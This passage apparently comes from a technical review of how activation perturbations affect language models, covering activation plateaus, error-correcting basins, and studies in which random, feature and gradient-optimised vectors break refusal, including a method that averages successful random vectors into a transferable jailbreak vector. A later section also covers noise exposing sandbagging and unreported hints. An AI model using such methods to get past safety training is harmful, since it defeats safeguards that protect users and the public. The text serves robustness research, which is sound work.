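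Using isotropic noise as a baseline had already caused some confusion about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Replacing GPT-2 small's activations with these approximations changed its predictions far more than adding isotropic noise of the same length as the approximation error, which looked like a serious fault in the autoencoders. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with covariance-matched noise, and most of the discrepancy disappeared, although it still varied by layer.

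Noise that matches the covariance of real activations still isn't a worst case, because activations can vary little along a direction that strongly affects the output. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the direction that most directly raises the score of a model's predicted token is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. Covariance-matched noise therefore also has only a small component along that direction.

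Studies of steering vectors can use stricter controls. Luo and colleagues draw one set of random vectors from the space spanned by the eight directions of greatest variance. Their steering vector is the average of the differences between paired activations, so they make a second set by randomly flipping the sign of each difference before averaging. This keeps the same data and method but scrambles the concept, though the result can still be partly aligned with the original steering vector.

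### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text and changed the last token's activation just before the second layer. In one version, they rotated the activation and kept its length constant. When they started from a real activation, the KL divergence barely moved until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. A perturbation at right angles to the activation needs a relative norm of 0.84 to rotate it that far. When they started from a sample of covariance-matched noise, the divergence began to rise immediately.

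The comparison between starting points matters because KL divergence has its minimum at zero perturbation, so any smooth curve of it starts out flat. The distance between late-layer activations doesn't have to start out flat, and it showed the same contrast. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured that distance in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using 1,000 perturbations for each kind of starting point. They also tested artificial activations assembled from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Real activations had the flattest surroundings, even when the artificial ones copied the angles between a real activation's components.

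Heimersheim and Mendel's second result, which has held up less well, was that the plateau ended sooner when they pushed a real activation towards another real activation than towards a covariance-matched random point. Heimersheim later added a note saying he had become less confident in this. The direction from an activation x to a target t is t − x, so part of every such perturbation erases x. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations and averaged the effect over about 2 million tokens. They found that differences between real activations had only slightly more effect than differences between covariance-matched ones.

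This objection applies best to perturbations added in a straight line. When an activation rotates at constant length, only the component of the direction perpendicular to the activation matters, so the −x term has no effect. Heimersheim and Mendel had seen the same contrast with such rotations. Lee and Heimersheim also acknowledge that averaging over 2 million tokens can blur plateaus that end at different points. Even so, covariance seems to explain much of the apparent special sensitivity to real directions.

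### Stable regions

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) took pairs of prompts and moved the last token's activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 even steps, measuring at each step how far the final-layer activation had moved. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the final-layer activation stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again, which is consistent with a plateau around each real activation. For two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly even rate.

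They also mapped two-dimensional slices through three real activations and coloured each point by how similar the model's output there was to its output at each of the three. In an untrained OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, patches of solid colour appeared and the borders between them sharpened. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the steepest part of the curve also became steeper with model size in both families tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues had seen similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma.

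They suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but the last token may explain much of the pattern. In the smallest model, pairs with the most gradual transitions consistently ended in the same token, even when the two texts had nothing else in common, and pairs with the sharpest transitions ended in different ones. This would be unsurprising so early in a model, where an activation is still mostly the token's own embedding.

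In *Activation Plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the flattening to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary steeper. Holding the attention outputs fixed during the interpolation had little effect, while holding the feed-forward outputs fixed removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost identical curves. The feed-forward networks seem to make the bracketed term in δ + [F(x + δ) − F(x)] cancel much of δ near a real activation and amplify it near a boundary. Very small perturbations are therefore a poor guide to larger ones, since a response that is negligible on the plateau can become large within a few more degrees.

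### Searching for sensitive directions

Random sampling is a slow way to find the directions along which a plateau is short. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) uses gradients to search for them. Its method, MELBO, adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts the vector's direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. MELBO needs no examples of a target behaviour and can work from a single prompt. Different random starting vectors can lead to different final directions.

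A vector that is too short does nothing, and one that is too long produces gibberish. For most of the prompts tested, learned vectors of an intermediate length produced fluent text that differed in substance from the original. Random vectors of the same length usually reworded the original answer or left it unchanged. Mack reports this as an impression from experiments and gives no success rate, but it matches the plateau results. It also means that someone can find influential directions without knowing in advance what effect those directions will have.

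### Single directions and their mixtures

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) is the fullest study of how plateaus depend on direction. It tests whether models treat the directions of features specially. Features are the properties of text that a model represents as directions in activation space. Many researchers believe that models use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. If a model treats those directions specially, a push along one feature should have more effect than an equally long push along a mixture of two.

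Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. They rotated the last token's activation a towards a direction d while keeping its length constant,

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖,

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. They made the change at layer 2 and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short text prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half of the highest response that the less responsive direction could reach, so that both directions were sure to cross it.

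The experiment used 33 contrastive directions, each the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts that differ in one concept. The concepts included gender, wealth, tense, honesty and refusal, along with natural and programming languages. From these directions, 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1 were kept.

To describe the results, they model the response to a perturbation v as

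R(v) = G(Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|^p),

where the fᵢ are directions of length 1, each wᵢ is the sensitivity along one of them, and G converts the sum into a response. Suppose two directions at right angles break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂ on their own. A mixture in the proportions cos φ and sin φ then breaks it at the angle α that satisfies

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

For p = 2 this curve is an ellipse. Rescaling the axes so that the two directions are equally sensitive turns it into a circle, so every mixture breaks the plateau at the same distance and the original directions can't be distinguished from their mixtures. For p above 2, the rescaled curve bulges outwards between the axes, so a mixture has to go further than either direction alone. As p goes to infinity, the curve approaches a square, where each direction has its own independent threshold.

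A model with p = 2 can still be far more sensitive in some directions than in others, as the matrix K shows, but it can't respond more strongly to each of a large set of features than to their mixtures. With p = 2 the sum is a quadratic form, which has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions, while superposition involves more features than that. If the eigenvalues differ, some mixtures of the most sensitive features will have more effect than the least sensitive feature.

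Fitting the curve to each pair in Gemma-2-9B gave these exponents:

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
| Average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| Main axes of variance (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |
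| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found the contrastive result in five other models from different families, and it held when they changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the measure of response. Mean exponents stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily to about 2.

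An exponent of 2.3 is fairly close to 2. Under the formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must have a sin α that is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either alone, which is about 5% more when p = 2.3. For an even mixture of 4,096 such directions, far more than the experiments tested, the factor would be 1.7. The true exponent may be higher, because contrastive directions only approximate a model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions whose cosine with the exact ones was about 0.8. With p = 3.2, the factor for 4,096 directions would still be only 4.8.

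Differences in the weights wᵢ may therefore matter more than the exponent. In a footnote, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive ones, measured by KL divergence. If the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, a perturbation in the least responsive directions would have to be up to about 8 times as long to produce the same divergence. With a single threshold, the least responsive directions never crossed it and the most responsive crossed it almost immediately, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each pair.

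### Error correction and simpler explanations

Superposition causes interference between features, and the way a network suppresses it might explain both the plateaus and the exponents. Because the features' directions overlap slightly, each active feature adds a small false signal to many others. A network that computes with these features has to suppress the false signals before they build up over the layers, for example by ignoring any feature whose signal is below a threshold. Isotropic noise resembles this interference. In 768 dimensions, its component along any one feature is typically 1/28 of its length, so it adds a faint signal to thousands of features and pushes few of them over their thresholds. A perturbation of the same length along a single feature's direction adds its full length to that feature's signal. In the flat-boundary model, small components still have an effect proportional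 to their size, but a threshold would remove them.

Covariance, the simplest rival explanation, accounts for much of the gap between isotropic noise and more realistic directions in GPT-2. It can't account for the plateaus, since points drawn from covariance-matched noise don't have them to the same degree. It also doesn't explain the exponents. An average of 30 random differences between activations has the covariance of real data without representing any concept, and its exponent was close to 2.

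Another possibility is that the model behaves erratically on activations unlike those that occurred in training. Heimersheim and Mendel concede that their plateau result could amount to little more than this. In a comment on their post, a reader named Lawrence argued that the results follow from two ordinary facts, neither of which requires superposition. A model that performs well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its output has to be stable around real activations. And if it reads information off along particular directions, a perturbation along one of them will have more effect than a random perturbation, which barely changes the activation along any of them. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment can't detect superposition, but replied that Lawrence had given a reason to expect stability without explaining how the model achieves it. When Heimersheim perturbed the last layer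 instead, the difference between real and random directions disappeared, which suggests that the intermediate layers produce the difference.

More recent evidence supports some form of active correction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) compared real activations with synthetic ones of matching covariance in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Real activations usually grew slightly longer from layer to layer, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. A layer can shorten a vector only by adding another that points partly against it, which rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. After several more layers, the synthetic activations grew at nearly the same rate as real ones, as if the model had moved them to a more normal region.

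Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that the path between two real activations crosses a barrier, a zone where the layers push nearby points apart. Pairs of covariance-matched activations mostly had no barrier between them. The barrier was higher for the real pair than for the covariance-matched pair in 94% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model. These results are hard to explain by covariance, but they don't show that the correction works feature by feature. The researchers note that a model might instead pull activations back towards a curved surface on which real ones lie. They also report from preliminary work that directions with a high exponent don't always behave like features.

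### Tolerance of noise and sensitivity to features

Which explanation is right matters little for the inference from random to optimised perturbations, because under all of them the mechanism that makes a model tolerate random noise need not protect it along feature directions. Nor could that protection be complete, since a model that did not respond to any change along the directions separating harmful from harmless requests could not treat the two differently. Somewhere between the activations of a harmful request and those of a harmless one, the model has to stop refusing, however flat the plateaus at either end. Training could move that boundary but could not remove it without also removing the model's ability to distinguish the requests.

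Error correction might even help a perturbation that has crossed a boundary, because the layers would then pull the activation towards the new region. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Activations from a refusal and from an ordinary answer lay in separate low-stretch regions, or basins. When the model was about to answer why the sky is blue, they moved the activation of the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens fell in the refusal basin too. Part of that persistence may come from the text, since a response that has begun as a refusal tends to continue as one. The demonstration also turned compliance into refusal, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants.

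The language experiments used larger samples. Adding a fixed vector to English activations in Llama-3.1-8B often made the next token Chinese. On web text, a vector with a carefully tuned length produced Chinese tokens 75% of the time. Adjusting the length for each activation, so that the activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring basin, raised this to 78%. The gain is small but consistent with the idea that basins influence what the model does.

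Apart from the refusal demonstration, the plateau and basin experiments measure how much a model's output or late activations change, and none of them measures safety. Even for the contrastive direction labelled "refusal", Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded only how far later activations moved, without checking whether the model refused anything. A large change in output may only reword a refusal, while a small change in the probability of the first word can occasionally determine whether a harmful answer follows. Much of the plateau evidence also comes from GPT-2, which has no refusal training. Most of the perturbations affected a single token early in the model, and noise added at every token and every generation step could behave quite differently.

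## What random perturbations do to refusal

Random perturbations sometimes make refusal fail. In an experiment with 1,000 random vectors per model, vectors half to three quarters as long as the activation turned about 4% of refusals into harmful answers, and longer vectors could raise that rate. A smaller experiment found no effect, but it could not have detected a rate of 4%.

### Random vectors as controls

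Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, looked for a vector that would move Llama-3.1-8B from refusing to complying. They built one from the difference between layer-9 activations from jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) that had worked and activations from ones that had failed. The vector had a significant effect on 9 of 99 prompts. As a control, they shuffled the vector's entries, which keeps its length but changes its direction, and tested the shuffled vector on those nine prompts. Harmful answers did not rise significantly on any of them, which Chia and Pan took as support for the view that only targeted perturbations can break refusal.

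The control was too small to support that. For each prompt, Fisher's exact test compared five ordinary answers with five perturbed ones. If none of the ordinary answers is harmful, the result is significant only when at least four of the perturbed answers are. On about 81% of prompts, the test would miss noise that broke refusal half the time, and it would almost never detect noise that broke refusal 5% of the time. The targeted vector needed only three harmful answers out of five, because it was compared with ten ordinary answers. Those nine prompts were also chosen because the targeted vector had already worked on them.

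Even a single random vector can have a large effect. A 2026 experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, used one Gaussian vector as the control for a steering vector that contrasted automated with human grading. The random vector hardly changed the model's score on a test of truthfulness. But in a role-play scenario that tempts the model to leak confidential documents, the model leaked them in 62% of runs with the vector added and 78% with it subtracted. At three times the strength, the figures were 48% and 94%. Leaking documents is a matter of safety behaviour, though not of refusal in the usual sense, and the truthfulness scores alone would not have revealed this effect.

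Luo and colleagues used far more draws, 320 isotropic vectors on Qwen3-14B, and matched them by their effect on neutral prompts instead of by length. Their steering vector was meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. No random vector affected sycophancy as much as the steering vector did, but on average the random vectors had 26.5% of its effect, with the same sign. If behaviour depended linearly on the perturbation, this average would be close to zero, because a random vector and its negative are equally likely and their effects would cancel out. Adding noise therefore shifted the model's behaviour one way on average, regardless of the noise's direction.

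The same data show that it means little for a steering vector to beat isotropic controls, because these were nearly orthogonal to it (their cosines with it had a standard deviation of only 0.014). Among all the vectors that Luo and colleagues tried, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the steering vector's effect. Controls made by flipping signs in the steering vector's own data can instead be too similar to it. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the four with a larger effect than the original had cosines above 0.8. A steering vector's failure to beat controls like these is therefore not evidence that its direction doesn't matter.

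### A thousand random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues measured how often random vectors break refusal in instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without a perturbation, the models refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests. The researchers then added one fixed random vector at a single layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer except special formatting tokens. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each combination of vector and request had only one outcome.

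The first tests used a single request, for bomb-making instructions, and varied the layer and strength of the perturbation. In the paper's February 2026 revision, strength is given as a relative norm and ranges from 0.25 to 2. Llama3.1-8B became more compliant at the top of this range, while compliance in Falcon3-7B peaked at 0.75. Above that, Falcon's text became incoherent, and the judge counts incoherent text as safe.

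Llama3.1-8B was most vulnerable to random perturbations at layer 16, halfway through the model, and much less vulnerable in late layers. Korznikov and colleagues infer that noise disrupts refusal while the model is still computing whether to refuse. The plateau experiments suggest a more general explanation, that a perturbation added earlier passes through more layers that can amplify it.

The main experiment used all 100 requests and 1,000 random vectors at the middle layer of each of three models. Korznikov and colleagues chose vector lengths that left the models' general abilities mostly intact. Llama3.1-8B's refusals failed at a relative norm of 0.75, where it lost less than 1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

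| Model and requests | Relative norm | Harmful compliance under random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, 100 requests | 0.75 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 requests | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| Falcon3-7B, bomb-making request | 0.75 | 3% |
| Llama3.1-8B, bomb-making request | 2 | 18% |
| Falcon3-7B, 99 other requests | tuned for compliance | 5.7% |
| Llama3.1-70B, 99 other requests | tuned for compliance | about 25% |

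Compliance varied widely between requests. Llama3.1-8B complied in 13% of cases when the request involved fraud or deception, but in only 0.1% when it involved sexual content or economic harm. Human annotators checked 100 Llama answers that the judge had flagged, one per request, and judged 94 of them harmful. Correcting for the other six would lower the 4.6% average only slightly. The check also implies that some random vector broke refusal for at least 94 of the 100 requests.

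The abstract of the first version of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues gave a range of 2–27% for random vectors, while the revised version and the ICLR 2026 listing give 1–13%. The range probably dropped because the revised paper takes its main results at moderate vector lengths, chosen to preserve MMLU scores. Its figure for fraud requests on Llama3.1-8B is also 13%, the top of the new range. Where the paper still tunes the strength for compliance, random vectors broke about a quarter of Llama3.1-70B's refusals, which is within the old range but well above the new one. The two ranges are consistent if the first describes the effect of random vectors at the most damaging strength and the second describes their effect at a strength someone might use for ordinary steering.

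### Vectors with a meaning

Korznikov and colleagues ran the same test with 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B. On the bomb-making request, these directions raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did at the same layer and strength. Over all 100 requests, the difference largely disappeared. The compliance rate was 4.6%, the same as for random vectors at layer 16, though a figure caption gives a range of 4.5% to 5.6%.

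That is a little surprising, since models tend to respond more strongly to feature directions than to random ones. But most features have nothing to do with refusal. A stronger response to the "modal verbs" feature, one of the most harmful, needn't affect refusal more than noise does.

Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request and 353 on at least five. (One caption gives 668 instead of 353, apparently left over from the earlier version.) The most harmful feature broke refusal on 35 requests. The labels of the worst features did not suggest that they were harmful, and a feature that broke refusal on one category of request was often no more likely than average to break it on another. Screening features on a few harmful requests would therefore miss many of the harmful features.

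Korznikov and colleagues also tried a feature labelled "brand identity" through Goodfire's public steering service, at its default settings. Llama3.1-8B answered all five harmful requests they show, sometimes after a disclaimer and sometimes by presenting the harmful text as fiction. They had picked the feature because it had done well in the earlier test, and they give no success rate. The case therefore shows that such a failure can happen in a real product, but not how often it would happen to someone who picked a feature for its meaning.

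### Overlap with the refusal direction

Korznikov and colleagues reject the explanation that the vectors that worked happened to point partly along the refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose removal makes a model stop refusing. They found that the 30 autoencoder features that broke refusal on the most requests had an average cosine of 0.027 with this direction, which they consider too small to matter.

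A small cosine doesn't rule out overlap, because on the flat-boundary model refusal could fail at a cosine of little more than the 0.016 typical of random vectors. For 4.6% of random vectors to cross the boundary at a relative norm of 0.75, the boundary would have to be at a relative norm of about 0.02, and any vector at that norm of 0.75 with a cosine above 0.026 would reach it.

The same reply works against a probabilistic version of the argument. A random vector has less than a 0.1% chance of having a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the refusal direction, yet 387 of the 1,000 random vectors broke at least five of Llama3.1-8B's refusals. This is a problem for the overlap explanation only if breaking refusal requires a cosine as large as 0.05, which nobody has shown.

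The individual cosines in the paper's appendix are better evidence that overlap with a single direction doesn't explain why some features broke so many requests. If overlap determined which features broke the most requests, and the features' cosines were spread like those of random vectors, the top seven out of 1,000 would have cosines of about 0.04 or more, all with the same sign. The seven that Korznikov and colleagues list range from −0.022 to 0.024, and three are negative.

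Each request could still have its own most vulnerable direction. A vector might overlap with the direction that matters for a phishing email but not with the one that matters for a bomb. That would fit the poor transfer between categories, and it is compatible with near-zero cosines with an average refusal direction. Some evidence also suggests that a model can have several such directions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied a different kind of refusal, where a model declines to answer a factual question instead of getting it wrong. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, 50 to 81 degrees apart, each of which turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal.

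### Could noise weaken every signal at once?

Another hypothesis is that random perturbations reduce refusals through layer normalisation. After a random vector is added, normalisation shrinks the original activation to about 1/√(1 + r²) of its former size, where r is the relative norm of the added vector. That is 80% at r = 0.75 and 45% at r = 2. Any signal that later layers use to detect harmful requests shrinks by the same factor. If the model refuses only when this signal exceeds some threshold, it would now answer requests whose signal was only just above it. The signals that carry the subject of the request shrink too, but they may still be strong enough for the model to answer it.

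This would explain why longer vectors weaken refusal more, at least until the text becomes incoherent. It could also explain why Luo and colleagues' random vectors shifted behaviour in a consistent direction. If it is right, a random vector and its negative should weaken refusal by the same amount, which would be easy to test.

Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because the vector's direction matters too. Of the 1,000 autoencoder features, 183 broke none of the 100 requests, while one broke 35. If only shrinkage were involved, every vector at a given strength would break roughly the same four or five. More plausibly, the added length reduces the margin on every request, and the direction determines which requests fail.

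### Averaging the vectors that worked

Korznikov and colleagues then built an attack from random vectors. They tuned the strength on the bomb-making request and tried random vectors until 20 had broken refusal, which typically took 100 to 500 trials. They averaged those 20, rescaled the average to the same length, and tested it on the other 99 requests. On average across models, compliance was about four times as high as with random vectors. It rose from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3-7B, but only doubled, to 50.4%, in Llama3.1-70B, and fell in Qwen2.5-32B.

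The average is an optimised perturbation even though each vector in it was random, because the experimenters chose the vectors by their effect. This optimisation was very weak, since the selection used only one yes-or-no result per trial. It is surprising that the average worked at all on other requests, given how poorly the individual vectors transferred.

The flat-boundary model shows how both results can hold. Suppose one random vector in ten breaks refusal on the first request and one in twenty breaks it on some other request. In 4,096 dimensions, the vectors that succeed on the first request have an average cosine of 0.027 with the worst-case direction for that request. Averaging 20 of them preserves this shared component, while the remaining parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. The rescaled average has a cosine of about 0.12 with the worst-case direction, nearly √20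 times as large. Even the best of a billion random vectors would have a lower cosine.

Now suppose that the worst-case directions for the two requests have a cosine of 0.2 with each other. A single vector that worked on the first request then has about a 9% chance of working on the second, instead of 5%, a difference that is easy to overlook. The average of 20 such vectors has a chance of nearly one half. A fairly slight similarity between requests is therefore enough to make the averaged vector work on many of them, even though the individual vectors seem specific to one request.

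The results for the autoencoder features also indicate that some directions are more harmful than others across many requests. If each feature had an independent 4.6% chance of breaking each request, fewer than 1% of features would have broken none, but 18% did.

The fall in Qwen2.5-32B shows that the method is unreliable. If the 20 vectors succeeded for reasons specific to the bomb-making request, or if the judge mislabelled some of them, averaging would reinforce something that doesn't help with other requests. In the models where the method worked, the result counts against shrinkage as the main mechanism, because the averaged vector outperformed random vectors that were at least as long.

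### Noise in other experiments

Noise can disrupt unwanted behaviour as well as refusal. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes tests that added random vectors at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In one test, the model had followed a visual hint to the answer of a maths question and was then asked to explain its choice. It usually left out the hint, but mentioned it more often with noise. Noise also made the model more likely to answer arithmetic questions correctly when the prompt had told it to answer like a toddler who can't count.

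A harder test used a model trained to do mathematics well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, noise did not improve its mathematics when the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled more freely, even the best of 100 random vectors helped only slightly. A test with a harmful question was inconclusive, because the model often answered it even without noise.

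The author also observed that MELBO vectors, which come from a gradient search for large effects on later layers, could produce more erratic text than random vectors eight times as long.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses random noise as a defence. The method adds noise to the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and combines the results of several noisy copies each time the model generates a token. It balanced resistance to jailbreak prompts with usefulness better than the defences the paper compared it with. This is consistent with the results on refusal, because the noise acts on a prompt that an attacker has tuned to get past a safeguard, and small changes can disrupt that tuning. Combining several copies also protects against a single unlucky draw, whereas adding one random vector to a model's residual stream has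 no such protection.

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026), by contrast, lists activation noise, reduced numerical precision and hardware faults among the ordinary changes that may be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. Gu, Huang and colleagues also report unsafe responses under minor internal perturbations in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*.

### How rarely refusal fails

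Random perturbations rarely make models with 7 or 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests when the random vector is at most three quarters as long as the activation. Compliance is more frequent for fraud requests even at that length, and it is not rare in Llama3.1-70B at the most damaging strength. The Llama3.1-70B result gives no reason to think larger models are more robust, although a single large model can't establish a trend. Late layers tolerate noise better than middle ones, but the evidence for this comes from one request.

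There are fewer measurements at smaller strengths. Given the 13% rate for fraud requests at a relative norm of 0.75, the flat-boundary model predicts a rate of about 0.04% at 0.25. An error of a few percentage points in the judge would be much larger than that rate, so confirming the prediction would take a great many draws and careful human checking.

The importance of a 4.6% rate depends on how often someone draws a new vector. A single vector that stays in place while the model handles 100 varied harmful requests will break refusal on about five of them on average. If each new vector has a 4.6% chance of breaking refusal on a given request, someone who keeps drawing vectors will need about 22 attempts on average to succeed. By that point they are selecting a vector for its effect, so the search is no longer random.

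Most of these results come from adding the same vector at every token, which is a harsher test than adding fresh noise at each one. Suppose refusal depends in a similar way on the activations at 100 token positions. The effects of a fixed vector all have the same sign, so they add up. The effects of independent noise of the same length partly cancel, so their total is typically only a tenth as large. Korznikov and colleagues' rates therefore probably overstate how often refusal would fail under noise that changes from token to token.

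## Perturbations found by optimisation

At the same length, a perturbation built from a gradient is much more damaging than a random one. Gu and colleagues added vectors to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each as long as the activation it was added to. Random vectors produced harmful answers to 41% of requests at the most vulnerable layer, and gradient-based vectors to 82%. The comparison probably understates the difference, because their gradient attack was crude and vectors that long do real damage even when they are random.

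### How an optimiser searches activation space

An optimiser needs a number to reduce. The harmfulness of an answer can't serve directly, because the model writes by picking discrete words one after another, and that choice has no gradient. Attacks therefore use a stand-in L, usually the model's loss on the opening words of a compliant answer, which is high when the model finds those words improbable. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then repeats two steps. It moves the perturbation a short distance η against g, the gradient of L with respect to the activation,

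δ ← δ − η·g/‖g‖,

and if δ is now longer than the permitted length ε, it shrinks δ back to that length,

δ ← ε·δ/‖δ‖.

If the boundary is flat, the gradient g points in the same direction everywhere, so a single step of length ε gives the worst-case perturbation. In real models, g changes as the activation moves, so finding the worst case takes repeated steps. On an activation plateau, the gradient at the starting point may be a poor indicator of where the nearest boundary is.

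A search can fail to find a perturbation that causes an error even when one exists. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a classifier's robust accuracy as the share of images for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. An attack can only put an upper bound on this share, because a stronger attack might succeed where it failed. Attacks on language models can also fail because they optimise for a compliant opening as a stand-in for full compliance, and a model can produce that opening and then refuse. Optimising for longer doesn't necessarily help. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that perturbations from the end of the search worked less well than earlier ones.

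### Continuous vectors and discrete tokens

Schwinn and colleagues left the embeddings of the harmful request unchanged and appended extra vectors, which didn't have to match any real token. They optimised these vectors together and put no limit on their length. When they tailored the vectors to each request, the attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests in every model.

For that figure, a request counted as broken if any response during the search contained no refusal phrase. Counting only the first response that contained the target opening gave rates as low as 68.5%. Attacked models also produced text with lower perplexity (more predictable text) than usual, which is some evidence that it wasn't gibberish, although repetitive text is predictable too. A separate classifier rated the attacked responses as significantly more toxic for most models.

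Searching over tokens is much harder than searching over activations. Tokens are discrete, and a vocabulary may have 50,000 of them. The gradient only predicts the effect of small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Token attacks therefore tend to use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one.

An experiment by Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, suggests that most of the benefit comes from testing the candidates. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens in passages of text to make GPT-2 predict the text as badly as possible. Its average loss was 3.92 on the original text and 8.52 with random replacements. Using only the gradient's first choice at each position gave 8.91, barely worse than random, while testing the top 100 candidates gave 11.65. (The attack kept a replacement only if it raised the loss, so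 the first-choice version may have made fewer replacements.)

With limited computing power, a token search can fail where a search over vectors would succeed. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, searched for tokens that suppress the refusal direction inside the model. The search worked better when its objective covered every layer and position instead of a single one, but with the computation available, the larger models resisted it. This result is weak evidence of how well the same models would resist a direct attack on their activations.

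Other work changes the embeddings of the user's own tokens and leaves the visible prompt unchanged. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) does this to bypass the model's refusals. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) also optimises prompt embeddings, but to make answers safer. The method doesn't require knowing whether a request is harmful, so a defender who controls the model can use the same technique as an attacker.

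### How much text one activation can control

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker could dictate by changing the activations of a few tokens. The experiments used small models without refusal training, mainly EleutherAI's Pythia family. In each trial, Fort drew a random context and a random target text, then optimised a perturbation to the embeddings of the context's first *a* tokens to make the model continue with the target.

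Short targets nearly always succeeded and long ones failed. The length at which half of the target tokens came out right, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked:

t_max = κ·a.

For Pythia-1.4B, κ was about 120, so a perturbation of one token's activation could control a text of roughly 100 tokens. This threshold requires only half the tokens to be right, so a text the attacker dictates in full has to be somewhat shorter. In one demonstration, changing the 1,024 numbers in a single token's activation made a model recite a 40-token poem, and changing 25 of them made it complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle".

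Fort also expressed the result in bits. If an activation has d entries of p bits each and the vocabulary has V tokens, the number of input bits per controlled output bit is

χ = d·p / (κ·log₂V).

In the smallest Pythia model, each token's activation has 512 entries of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits in total. The model's κ of 24.2 corresponds to about 378 bits of output, so χ is 21.7. Because one 16-bit entry holds about as much information as the choice of one token (15.6 bits), χ is also roughly the number of entries an attacker needs per output token.

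The abstract's range of 16 to 25 bits applies only to the Pythia models, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters, and one of those needed 15. The other models needed more, from 27 bits for Phi-1.5 to 49 for Phi-1. Phi-1's activations are as wide as Pythia-1.4B's, but one Phi-1 activation controlled only a third as many tokens, so width can't be the only factor. The bit counts are nominal, because a model may not respond to all 16 bits of each entry.

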